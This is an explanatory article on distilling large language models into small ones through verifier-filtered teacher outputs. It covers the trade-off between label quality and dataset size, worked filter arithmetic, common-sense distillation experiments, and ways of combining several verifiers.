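# Training small language models on verifier-filtered outputs of large ones: label quality against dataset size

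## How does a large model's filtered output become training data for a small one?

Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to behave like a larger one, the teacher. In the form now common for language models, the teacher writes answers to a large set of prompts, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the student trains on the accepted ones. The verifier can be a short program that compares final answers, a set of software tests, or another neural network. Distillation is attractive mostly because a small model is much cheaper to run, and a large one can write hundreds of thousands of worked solutions.

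The method became popular for reasoning tasks in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models trained on the outputs of its R1 model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts more than a dozen open projects that have since used the same approach.

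### From prompt to student

A good deal of filtering happens to the prompts before the teacher generates any answers. In *Closing the Data Loop*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 11.4 million questions for a mathematics dataset called ODA-Math-460k. Removing duplicates and questions that overlapped with standard test sets left 4.3 million. They then dropped proofs, because a program cannot easily grade them, and multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, because a lucky guess would pass. The choice of verifier therefore affected which questions were kept. Finally, they removed problems that were too easy (a small model, Qwen3-8B, solved them at least once in four tries) and those that seemed impossible or ambiguous (a stronger model failed all five tries). About 460,000 problems remained, 4 percent of the original pool.

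Next, the teacher model generates outputs for each prompt. A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore give different outputs, and developers usually generate several. Gao and colleagues generated five reasoning traces per problem with their teacher, AM-Thinking-v1. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer.

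A verifier then checks the teacher's outputs. Drawing several outputs and keeping only those the verifier accepts is called rejection sampling. Gao and colleagues used a trained model, CompassVerifier-7B, which takes the problem, the teacher's output and a reference answer and returns a 1 or a 0. They added only the outputs that scored 1 to the dataset.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning. The student is already a working language model, and training adjusts its parameters to make each token of the accepted output more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The prompt does not count towards the loss.

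Programming data follows the same steps with a different check. In Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), the teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked as an agent inside real software repositories, running commands and editing files for up to 100 steps per attempt. It made 258,134 attempts at 51,201 tasks. In 155,144 of them, about 60 percent, the final code passed all of the repository's tests, and the developers trained students only on those. A 32-billion-parameter student solved 59.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real bug reports and requests, and a 4-billion-parameter student solved 43.0 percent. Without a student trained on all the attempts for comparison, it is unclear how much the filter contributed to these scores.

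### Why text alone is enough

In classical distillation, the student trains to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a passage. These probabilities carry a lot of information, including which wrong tokens the teacher rates as likely. The method requires access to the teacher's internals, and it is harder to apply when the two models split text into tokens differently. A developer using a commercial model such as GPT-5 or Claude gets only text back. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this setting black-box distillation, and the standard method there is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text.

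It is not obvious that this should count as distillation at all. The argument that it does goes through cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. For a prompt x and a possible response y, the cross-entropy between teacher and student is

H = − Σ P_teacher(y | x) · log P_student(y | x)

where the sum runs over every response that the teacher could write. H equals a constant that depends only on the teacher, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Pushing H down therefore pulls the student towards the teacher.

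Nobody can compute that sum, since the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. But it is a weighted average, with the teacher's probabilities as the weights, so it has a second form:

H = the expected value of − log P_student(y | x), when y is a sample from the teacher

An expected value can be estimated by sampling, so the developer can draw many responses from the teacher, compute − log P_student(y | x) for each, and take the mean. The teacher's probabilities affect this mean only through how often each response is drawn, so the method works even when the developer cannot see them. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) relied on this because its teacher was GPT-3, whose full distribution was not available to the researchers. Written out token by token, − log P_student(y | x) is the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

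The estimate improves with the number of samples. Suppose a teacher solves a certain problem by algebra 70 percent of the time and by drawing a diagram 30 percent of the time. A thousand samples would contain about 700 algebra solutions and 300 diagram solutions, and the student would minimise its loss by reproducing that split. Given only one sample, it would do so by putting all the probability on the method used there. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same loss at the level of tokens, where a single token with probability one replaces the teacher's probabilities over many tokens. Real datasets hold one or a handful of responses per prompt, so the approximation presumably depends on the student generalising across similar prompts.

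Training on filtered outputs has other drawbacks. Chen and colleagues point out that the student sees only good examples, so it gets no signal about what to avoid. It also learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes, so early errors can compound over a long answer.

### What the filter does to the target

Let A(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts response y to prompt x, and 0 if it rejects it. The accepted responses are no longer samples from the teacher. They are samples from

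P_filtered(y | x) = P_teacher(y | x) · A(x, y) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the probability that the verifier accepts a random response to that prompt. Dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one again. West and colleagues introduced this product as a "critical teacher", for an experiment in which a trained classifier screened GPT-3's statements of common sense. The result is more general. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that fine-tuning on positively rewarded samples minimises the cross-entropy to the sampling distribution multiplied by the reward, and a verifier's 0 or 1 is the simplest reward there is.

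The formula implies that filtering removes some responses without improving the rest or changing their relative frequencies. If the teacher writes one acceptable solution three times as often as another, so does the filtered teacher.

Filtering does change the mix of prompts. Even with a perfect verifier, it tilts the data towards problems the teacher already gets right more often. If the teacher makes eight attempts at each of two problems, and its success rate is 90 percent on one and 10 percent on the other, the easy problem contributes 7.2 examples on average and the hard one 0.8. There is a 43 percent chance that the hard problem contributes none.

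Filtering reduces coverage, the range of problems, difficulties and styles that the data represent. More attempts at each problem recover some of it. On one of Together AI's three sources of tasks, the share of tasks with at least one passing attempt rose from 62.9 percent with one try to 80.3 percent with eight. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) had each teacher answer each query repeatedly until a response passed.

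Coverage has no agreed unit. The number of examples is a poor measure, since ten thousand near-copies of one solution cover very little. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls coverage "a recipe, not a count". Coverage does seem to matter, though. Yan and colleagues drew 50,000 mathematics responses from one teacher at a low sampling temperature, which concentrates the output on the teacher's most likely phrasings, and another 50,000 at a higher temperature. The student trained on the more varied set had a higher training loss but scored 1.4 points better on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 4.2 points better on the 2025 edition. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so these gaps, especially the first, are weak evidence.

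### Exact checks and learned verifiers

Some verifiers apply a fixed rule. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, and a unit test runs a program and checks its output. Others, called learned verifiers, are trained models: classifiers, reward models that return a score, or ordinary language models prompted for a verdict. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), an early and influential paper from OpenAI, trained a model to judge solutions to school math problems, but used it to pick the best of 100 answers at test time rather than to filter training data.

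Many pipelines combine programmatic checks with model-based ones. Tian and colleagues checked mathematics with a rule-based program, followed by a language model where necessary, ran code against up to ten tests, and scored conversation with a reward model.

An exact rule can still misjudge an answer. A verifier's true accept rate is the probability that it keeps a correct example, and its false accept rate is the probability that it keeps an incorrect one. A perfect verifier would have rates of 100 and 0 percent. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular answer checkers for mathematics. More than 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86 percent of the right answers. The right answers they rejected were typically written in a different form from the key, such as "180 minutes" where the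 key had "3 hours".

Unit tests tend to err the other way, because a wrong program can pass a thin set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that language models acting as judges also mostly lean towards accepting. There are exceptions, one of which is in the table below.

All of these rates depend on how correctness is defined, usually by the final answer alone. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their solutions this way and noted that some reach the right number through flawed reasoning. A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts these solutions, and under this definition accepting them doesn't count as an error.

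### The arithmetic of one filter

Suppose a teacher writes 100,000 outputs, of which 70 percent are correct, and a verifier keeps 90 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the incorrect ones. The verifier then keeps 63,000 correct outputs and 6,000 incorrect ones. The yield, the share of outputs that the filter keeps, is 69 percent. The label quality, the share of kept outputs that are correct, is 63,000 out of 69,000, or 91.3 percent. The 31,000 discarded outputs include 7,000 correct ones.

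In symbols, with p for the share of correct outputs before filtering, t for the true accept rate and f for the false accept rate:

yield = p·t + (1 − p)·f

label quality = p·t / yield

Label quality thus depends on how often the teacher is right as well as on the verifier. On harder problems, where the teacher gets only 20 percent right, the same verifier would keep 18,000 correct and 16,000 incorrect outputs, and label quality would drop to 52.9 percent. A developer who measures a filter on easy problems and then applies it to hard ones will overestimate the quality of the labels.

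The next table estimates how three verifiers would filter the original 100,000 outputs, based on error rates that Gupta and Joshi report. The rates for the first two verifiers come from the MATH-500 benchmark, and those for the third come from a different set with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so the comparison is rough.

| Verifier | True accept rate | False accept rate | Outputs kept | Label quality |
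|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 90% | 20% | 69,000 | 91.3% |
| Rule-based answer checker | 89.6% | 0% | 62,720 | 100% |
| Language model as verifier | 83.8% | 33.6% | 68,740 | 85.3% |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 60.8% | 2.0% | 43,160 | 98.6% |

The rule-based checker is usually the best choice when a reliable answer key exists. Without one, a developer has to use a method like those in the last two rows, and both have drawbacks.

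Many learned verifiers return a score, and the developer sets a cutoff that determines how strict the filter is. Tian and colleagues used 0.9 for every kind of task, so code with ten tests could fail one and still be kept. Raising the cutoff can only shrink the kept set, since any output that passes at 0.95 also passes at 0.9. If higher-scoring outputs are more likely to be correct, raising the cutoff removes a larger share of the incorrect outputs than of the correct ones, and label quality rises.

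A stricter filter makes the labels more accurate but also discards correct examples. Moving from the illustrative verifier to the reward model in the table would remove 5,400 wrong examples and 20,440 right ones, nearly four right for every wrong. The correct examples lost are likely to come disproportionately from hard problems. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 49.0 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter.

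## What happens to the data and the student when one learned verifier is tightened?

Changing only the cutoff helps show what strictness does, and West and colleagues came close to doing this in 2021. They generated one large dataset with GPT-3, trained one verifier, applied it at four cutoffs, and had people rate the data that remained at each cutoff. The models are long obsolete, and the task, writing down everyday common sense, is far from today's reasoning problems. But the measurements are unusually complete and cover both the data and the students.

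### Generating the data

The data follow the format of ATOMIC, a human-written collection of common-sense knowledge. Each entry is a triple of an event, a relation and an inference. For example, if X starts running (the event), then as a result (the relation) X gets in shape (the inference). West and colleagues used seven relations, which cover X's intentions, needs, wants, feelings and later actions, how other people see X, and what could prevent the event.

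Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, wrote 165,000 distinct events. A smaller version, Curie, then wrote ten inferences for every combination of event and relation, because using Davinci for nearly 12 million inferences would have cost too much. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million triples. The team estimated that this data cost about $6,000 and that the 600,000 comparable triples in ATOMIC cost about $40,000.

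Three crowdworkers then rated each of 3,000 generated triples. A triple counted as acceptable if most of its raters thought it at least sometimes or likely true. By this standard, 78.5 percent of the GPT-3 triples were acceptable, compared with 86.8 percent of a sample from ATOMIC. GPT-3 had produced ten times as much data at a sixth of the price, but its acceptance rate was eight points lower.

### Ten thousand judgements

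To train the verifier, the team collected one human judgement on each of 10,000 random triples, using 8,000 for training and the rest for tuning and testing. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a small language model often used for classification, which worked best when first trained on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They also tried a filter that needs no human labels and scores each triple by the probability GPT-3 gave the text it had generated, but this filter was much worse at telling good triples from bad.

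Ten thousand judgements is one for every 646 triples. Workers earned 17 cents per task, so the labels cost at most $1,700, while judging the whole dataset once could have cost $1.1 million. This saving is the main practical attraction of a learned verifier.

The verifier can also spread mistakes in the human labels to the rest of the data. Only one person judged each training triple, and when three people rated the same triples in the evaluation, their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random errors partly cancel out over 8,000 labels, but a bias that most raters share does not, and the verifier will apply it to millions of triples.

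In a smaller experiment, West and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each of two open models, GPT-J and T5-11B, on even fewer labels (1,400 judgements per verifier). Keeping the best-scoring 30 percent of the output raised the acceptable share from 71.7 to 87.8 percent for GPT-J, and from 64.7 to 92.2 percent for T5-11B. Each test set had only 300 triples, so each figure after filtering is based on about 90.

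### What each cutoff cost

The table gives the results for the main dataset. A triple is "distinct" if its wording does not overlap heavily with another inference for the same event and relation. The last column is the share of a student's own answers that people accepted.

| Training data | Triples | Acceptable | Distinct triples | Student's answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 4.38 million | 78.4% |
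| GPT-3, loosest cutoff | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 3.68 million | no student |
| GPT-3, second cutoff | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 3.25 million | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, third cutoff | 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.33 million | no student |
| GPT-3, strictest cutoff | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.00 million | 87.5% |
| Human-written (ATOMIC) | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.56 million | 81.5% |

The loosest cutoff removed about a fifth of the data and was enough to bring label quality above that of the human-written set. Each tighter cutoff improved quality further, but a larger share of the additional triples it removed were acceptable. The sizes and acceptance rates in the table imply that this share was about 42 percent for the loosest cutoff, 69 percent between the first and second cutoffs, 83 percent in the next step, and 90 percent in the last.

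At the loosest cutoff, the verifier accepted about 88 percent of GPT-3's acceptable triples and about 42 percent of the unacceptable ones. At the strictest cutoff, it accepted 47 percent and 6 percent, so it discarded over half of the acceptable triples.

### What the verifier removed

In some of the rejected triples, the event and the inference each make sense alone but contradict each other. For example, X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. Others had an awkward or implausible part, such as an event in which someone "has a fire in the bath".

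To find out how much each kind mattered, the team trained verifiers on only part of the triple and scored them by average precision, which is high when a verifier ranks acceptable triples above unacceptable ones. A random ranking scored 79.3, a verifier given only the inference 81.9, and one given only the event 86.2. A version that used both parts but could not account for how they fit together scored 87.1, and the full verifier scored 94.0. So roughly half of the full verifier's advantage over chance came from detecting bad phrasing in either part, and the rest from checking whether the parts were consistent.

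West and colleagues found that stricter filtering made the data more varied, which counters the worry that a strict verifier keeps only bland, similar statements. The distinct share of the data rose from 68 percent without a filter to 80 percent at the strictest cutoff. They suggested that GPT-3 may use stock sentence patterns when it writes nonsense, which would make the nonsense easy to recognise, and they called for further study.

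The distinct share may have risen simply because the dataset shrank. The dataset started with an average of 5.6 inferences for each combination of event and relation, and ended with about 2.2. A triple with fewer neighbours is less likely to resemble one of them, so even deleting triples at random should have raised the distinct share. The absolute number of distinct triples fell by more than half, and that number is arguably more important for coverage.

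*CANDLE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset, used two language models to expand ATOMIC. ChatGPT turned specific events into general concepts (exercising in the gym became "healthy lifestyle"), and Llama 2 turned the concepts back into new specific events. Tightening the filter on Llama 2's output raised the acceptable share from 77.9 to 94.5 percent and cut the data from 6.18 million to 2.2 million entries, much like the GPT-3 results. The share of unique entries rose from 11 to 17 percent for Llama 2's output but fell from 14 to 10 percent for ChatGPT's concepts. Whether filtering makes data more or less repetitive seems to depend on the kinds of mistakes the teacher makes.

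### The students

Each student was a copy of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) trained for one pass through its dataset. The students then generated inferences for 1,000 unseen combinations of event and relation from ATOMIC, and crowdworkers rated the inferences.

The team tried two cutoffs, and the student improved with each, from 78.4 percent to 82.9 percent and then to 87.5 percent at the stricter one. With 1,000 ratings per student, a gap of under about three points could easily be noise, but both gains are larger than that. The student trained on the strictest set also clearly beat the one trained on human-written data, which reached 81.5 percent, while the 82.9 percent student's lead over it was small enough to be noise.

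The acceptable share of the training data rose by 17.9 points between the unfiltered and the strictest set, and the student's score rose by about half as much, 9.1 points.

All three students also beat GPT-3, which scored 73.3 percent. The team generated GPT-3's answers by the same method as the dataset, so the comparison presumably used Curie rather than the much larger Davinci. That may partly explain why the students scored higher.

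### Was it really quality over quantity?

West and colleagues concluded that quality matters as well as quantity, because the smallest of the three GPT-3 datasets produced the best student. That seems right for this dataset, but it is harder to generalise because even the strictest filter left 2.5 million triples, four times as many as ATOMIC. If a model of this size had already learned most of what it could from two million short statements, losing four million more would do it almost no harm.

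The student trained on human-written data fits that explanation. It had only 600,000 triples, of which 86.8 percent were acceptable. A straight line through the scores of the first two GPT-3 students predicts 81.3 percent at that label quality, and the actual score was 81.5 percent. The tenfold difference in dataset size apparently had no effect, although the test events came from ATOMIC, which probably helped the student trained on it.

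The student was still improving at the strictest cutoff tested, so the experiment also did not find the point where further tightening makes the student worse. Such a point must exist, because a filter that rejects everything leaves nothing to train on.

The team also did not train a student on a random 2.5 million of the unfiltered triples. Without that control, the 9.1 points are the benefit of cleaner data minus whatever the lost data would have added.

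Later experiments filled this gap in other settings. In *Localized Symbolic Knowledge Distillation for Visual Commonsense Models* (2023), Park, Hessel and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions, answers and justifications about parts of images, and trained a verifier on 20,000 human-judged examples. They then trained students on about 300,000 examples each, whatever the verifier's cutoff. Stricter filtering kept improving the student on two easier tasks. On two harder ones, including choosing the right justification for an answer, scores rose up to a point and then fluctuated.

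Park and colleagues also varied the dataset's size while keeping the filter on. A nearly sevenfold increase, from 150,000 to a million examples, improved five of six test scores by only 0.1 to 3.6 points and lowered the sixth by 0.7.

*AlpaGasus* (2023) trained students on 9,000 instruction-following examples, selected for quality from a set of 52,000. These students beat both a control group trained on a random 9,000 and students trained on all 52,000, so the strict filter helped even though it left only thousands of examples.

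The test is also limited because the raters judged whether a student's answers were acceptable, which is what the verifier had learned to predict. A student that always gave safe, obvious answers would score well. Nobody measured whether students trained on stricter data produced a narrower range of inferences.

### A better teacher leaves less to remove

Two years later, *NovaCOMET* (West, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with newer models. GPT-3.5 was the teacher for the inferences, the student had 11 billion parameters, and the verifier was trained on 20,000 judgements. The dataset of about 2.2 million entries cost roughly $400 to generate. More than half of it remained even when the cutoff was a 99 percent chance, as predicted by the verifier, that an entry was plausible.

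This time filtering made little difference. On a set of ATOMIC prompts, raters gave the filtered student 0.848 out of 1 and the unfiltered one 0.847. On three other tasks, the filtered student was slightly ahead once, tied once and slightly behind once. Each score is based on 100 examples, so none of these gaps means much. The results are equally consistent with filtering having no effect, although *NovaCOMET* presents the filtered model as particularly effective. The most likely reason for the small difference is that the newer teacher made fewer mistakes, though the larger student may also have been less affected by them.

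Some later studies of reasoning tasks found that filtering harmed students. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that students did worse without the teacher's incorrect answers, and *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the harm grew with the amount of data removed.

### Repeating the cycle

A verifier can also improve the model that generates the data. *I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 XL instead of a large teacher to generate short general statements, such as that a friendship can last for years. The researchers restricted the model's choice of words to keep the statements brief, and trained a verifier on about 12,000 human-judged examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the statements the verifier accepted, and generated again. Before filtering, 45 percent of the original model's statements were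 valid, rising to 58 percent after one round of fine-tuning and 62 percent after two.

The final, filtered collection was more than 90 percent valid, against 82 percent for the best version of GPT-3 tested. This comparison favors the small model because only its statements had been filtered by a verifier. When neither model's output was filtered, GPT-3's validity rate was 20 points higher.

Bhagavatula and colleagues expected the gains to shrink with further rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) later found this pattern in a model that draws handwritten digits. With a filter, repeated retraining improved the images at first, but the gains then levelled off. Without a filter, the images quickly got worse. The improvement depended on the verifier having seen more real digits than the generator. When the generator started with all 60,000 real images, filtering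 prevented the decline but did not improve the images.

### Who makes the judgements now

In newer pipelines, language models often do the judging that crowdworkers did in 2021. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a filter that selects material suitable for primary school from a large collection of web pages. Having a language model judge every page would have cost about $46 million, so the model labelled only a subset, and cheaper classifiers trained on those labels judged the rest. On two test sets, the filter kept 35 to 42 percent of the suitable documents and almost none of the others, making it stricter than the strictest GPT-3 cutoff.

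*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how volunteers labelled a sample of the fine-tuning data for the Swiss language model Apertus. The developers used these labels to compare and calibrate several candidate classifiers, then chose one built on Qwen3-32B to label the full dataset.

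## How can several verifiers be combined into one filter?

The verifier that West and colleagues trained predicted only whether people would accept a short statement. A long reasoning trace can go wrong in more ways. An answer checker catches a wrong final answer but accepts a right one reached through invalid reasoning. A classifier trained on the quality of explanations may catch the invalid reasoning but miss an arithmetic slip. A format check, which confirms that the output is complete and has an answer in the expected place, catches neither error but takes almost no compute.

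Developers combine verifiers to catch more kinds of faults and to judge a single fault, usually a wrong answer, more reliably. These two aims need different rules for combining the verdicts.

### Different checks for different faults

Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), in *Minerva*, built a filter in which the answer check alone would be almost worthless. Their models read descriptions of security flaws and attacks and return the matching code from a standard catalogue. One catalogue has 944 codes for types of software weakness, so a model often fails all eight of its attempts at a prompt and produces nothing to learn from. In that case their method, MinervaRL, shows the model the right answer and asks for a short explanation that leads to it. The model then trains on that explanation as a response to the original prompt, which doesn't contain the answer. (The explanations come from a running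 average of the student's own recent versions, so there is no larger teacher here.)

A model that has seen the answer can copy it out under any explanation at all. It can also leak, meaning that it gives away where the answer came from. One explanation in the paper chose a code after "considering the provided techniques", which makes no sense to a student that was provided with none. MinervaRL therefore puts each explanation through three checks:

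1. A program compares the final answer with the key.
2. A set of simple rules rejects explanations that contain telltale phrases, have fewer than 100 characters of reasoning, share almost no words with the task, or repeat themselves.
3. A small neural network, which looks for short patterns of words, scores the quality of the reasoning and rejects anything below 0.5.

If several explanations for the same prompt survive, only the one with the highest score goes into the training data.

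The neural network was trained on explanations that a language model had sorted into good and bad. All of them had correct final answers, so the network had to learn to distinguish them by their reasoning. On 12,800 held-out explanations, it accepted 84 percent of the good ones and 19 percent of the bad ones. Leaks made up 61 percent of the bad explanations it accepted, although the rules in the second step would presumably have caught some of those. The good explanations it rejected came mostly from open-ended tasks, where acceptable reasoning varies more in style.

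Alam and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter student with parts of the filter removed. Averaged over 12 tests, the full method scored 60.2, the version without the neural network 57.7, and the version with no filtering 57.8. The network seems to have helped, while the rules seem to have added nothing without it. But the team trained each version only once, and on one of the two validation sets the version without the network scored a point higher than the full method, so some of the difference may be luck.

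This arrangement is a cascade, in which an example reaches the next check only if it passed the one before. A cascade keeps the same examples as a filter that runs every check and requires a pass on each, but it can use much less compute. Suppose three checks use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute per example, and each accepts 90 percent of correct outputs and 20 percent of incorrect ones, like the illustrative verifier used earlier. Running all three on 100,000 outputs, 70 percent of them correct, would take 11.1 million units. If the checks run in order from least to most compute, the second runs on only 69,000 outputs and the third on about 57,900 (if their errors are unrelated), which reduces the total to 6.6 million units. The reverse order reduces it by only 3 percent.

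Majority voting would be a mistake when the verifiers check for different faults, because an explanation with leaked reasoning would still pass by two votes to one if its answer were correct and its format tidy.

### Several votes on the same fault

Voting makes more sense when all the verifiers judge the same thing. A unanimous filter keeps an output only if every verifier accepts it, a majority filter keeps it if more than half do, and an any-one filter keeps it if at least one does.

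In this example, three verifiers check the same 100,000 outputs, each with the illustrative accept rates of 90 percent for correct outputs and 20 percent for incorrect ones. We assume for now that they err independently, so once we know whether an output is correct, knowing one verifier's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. The probability that all three accept an output is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 if it is correct and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 if it is incorrect. The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table.

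| Verifiers that accept | Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51,030 | 240 | 99.5% |
| Two | 17,010 | 2,880 | 85.5% |
| One | 1,890 | 11,520 | 14.1% |
| None | 70 | 15,360 | 0.5% |

The unanimous filter keeps the top row, the majority filter the top two, and the any-one filter the top three.

| Filter | Outputs kept | Label quality | Correct outputs discarded |
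|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 69,000 | 91.3% | 7,000 |
| Unanimous | 51,270 | 99.5% | 18,970 |
| Majority | 71,160 | 95.6% | 1,960 |
| Any-one | 84,570 | 82.7% | 70 |

The majority filter keeps more of the correct outputs and fewer of the incorrect ones than a single verifier does, but it requires three times as much verification. Moving the cutoff on one verifier can't improve both numbers at once.

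Going from majority to unanimous removes 2,880 more incorrect outputs and 17,010 more correct ones, or about six correct for every incorrect. That looks like a poor trade, but it depends on how often the teacher is right. If only 20 percent of the outputs were correct, the same step would remove 7,680 incorrect outputs and 4,860 correct ones, and raise label quality from 70.0 to 95.8 percent. (Which rule produces the best student is a separate question, since it depends on how much harm a wrong example does.)

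Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) used a unanimous rule in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*. They were writing test questions rather than training data, so a wrong answer key would have been a serious problem. GPT-4o-mini added a step to a simple arithmetic problem, and two models from other companies, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-70B, then solved the new problem. If either got a different answer from GPT-4o-mini's, the team discarded the new step and tried again. They started with 2,300 problems, ran the whole process three times with 15 attempts per problem each time, and ended up with about 1,500 longer problems. They list the low yield among the method's limitations.

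Having a second model solve the problem again is a stricter test than having it judge an existing solution. Two models that make unrelated mistakes will rarely reach the same wrong number, so a wrong answer should pass only if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

An any-one rule is useful when the first verifier rarely accepts wrong answers but rejects too many right ones, as answer checkers often do. Tian and colleagues, for example, backed up their rule-based checker with a language model. But most of what the checker rejects is wrong, so the backup can let in many incorrect answers. With the error rates given earlier for a rule-based checker, the rejects from 100,000 outputs would include 7,280 correct answers and 30,000 incorrect ones. A backup with the error rates given for a language model would accept about 6,100 of the correct answers and 10,080 of the incorrect ones. A backup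 that can see the answer key should do much better, because it only has to recognise equivalent answers, such as 180 minutes and 3 hours.

### When verifiers make the same mistakes

All of these gains depend on the verifiers making different mistakes. If the three verifiers always agreed, every output would get three acceptances or none, so all three rules would keep the same 69,000 outputs as a single verifier, with the same label quality of 91.3 percent.

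Real verifiers fall somewhere between being independent and being copies of each other. The middle column below shows the case where they give identical verdicts on a random half of the outputs and judge the rest independently.

| Filter | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 51,270 at 99.5% | 60,135 at 94.8% | 69,000 at 91.3% |
| Majority | 71,160 at 95.6% | 70,080 at 93.5% | 69,000 at 91.3% |
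| Any-one | 84,570 at 82.7% | 76,785 at 86.6% | 69,000 at 91.3% |

The unanimous filter loses the most accuracy when the verifiers share errors, because it relies on three separate mistakes being unlikely. It lets through 240 incorrect outputs if errors are independent, 816 if the verifiers act as copies on just a tenth of the outputs, and 3,120 if half the errors are shared. A developer who multiplies the error rates together and expects 99.5 percent accuracy could easily get less.

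Verifiers that have nothing in common can still make related errors, because some problems are hard for all of them. Suppose that three verifiers each reject 1 percent of the correct responses to easy problems and 50 percent of those to hard ones. If their errors are independent within each group, all three will accept 97 percent of the correct responses to easy problems but only 12.5 percent of those to hard ones. A majority rule would keep 50 percent of the correct responses to hard problems, so requiring unanimity is especially bad for coverage of those problems.

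### Giving better verifiers more weight

Simple votes also treat all verifiers as equally good. If we know each verifier's accept rates, we can do better by calculating how likely an output is to be correct given all the verdicts. As before, t and f are a verifier's true and false accept rates, and p is the share of outputs that are correct before filtering. The odds that an output is correct start at p / (1 − p). Each acceptance multiplies them by that verifier's t / f, and each rejection by its (1 − t) / (1 − f), again assuming independent errors. The filter then keeps every output whose final odds are above some cutoff.

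For the illustrative verifier, an acceptance multiplies the odds by 4.5 and a rejection divides them by 8. If all the verifiers are like this one, the weighted rule amounts to counting votes, but if they differ, some votes count for more than others. The reward model in the earlier comparison accepted 60.8 percent of correct outputs and 2.0 percent of incorrect ones, while the language model accepted 83.8 and 33.6 percent. Suppose they disagree about an output that started with a 70 percent chance of being correct. A plain vote would be tied whichever one accepted it. Under the weighted rule, the chance rises to about 95 percent if the reward model accepts the output and the language model rejects it, and stays at 70 percent if it's the other way round.

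Finding t and f seems to require many outputs with known answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, a system that avoids this by estimating each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy, but the running example shows how it works. Each verifier accepts 69 percent of the outputs. If their verdicts were completely unrelated, two of them would both accept 0.69 × 0.69, or 47.6 percent. In fact they both accept 57.9 percent, because they are responding to the same thing, namely whether the output is correct. The better they are at detecting this, the more they agree. For independent errors, the excess is

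share both accept − (share 1 accepts × share 2 accepts) = p(1 − p) · (t₁ − f₁) · (t₂ − f₂)

Here the excess is 0.103. A small labelled sample is enough to estimate p, which is 0.7, so the product of the two brackets must be 0.49. Three verifiers make three pairs and give three such products, from which we can solve for each bracket separately. Each one turns out to be 0.7. We also know that p·t + (1 − p)·f = 0.69, and the only rates that satisfy both conditions are t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. (Strictly, the equations would work just as well if every verifier were worse than chance, so we have to assume that they aren't.)

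Weaver applies the same idea to dozens of verifiers. It turns their scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the verifiers that seem least informative, and then searches for the accept rates that best fit all the observed patterns of agreement. The labelled sample is 1 percent of the data, which in some cases means five to ten questions.

The method's weak point is that it assumes the verifiers' errors are independent. If we applied these equations to three copies of the illustrative verifier, the copies would always agree, and the equations would give a true accept rate of 99 percent and a false accept rate of about zero, when the real rates are 90 and 20 percent. The method can't distinguish agreement on correct answers from agreement caused by a shared bias. A larger labelled sample would expose the problem, but the method is meant to avoid the need for one.

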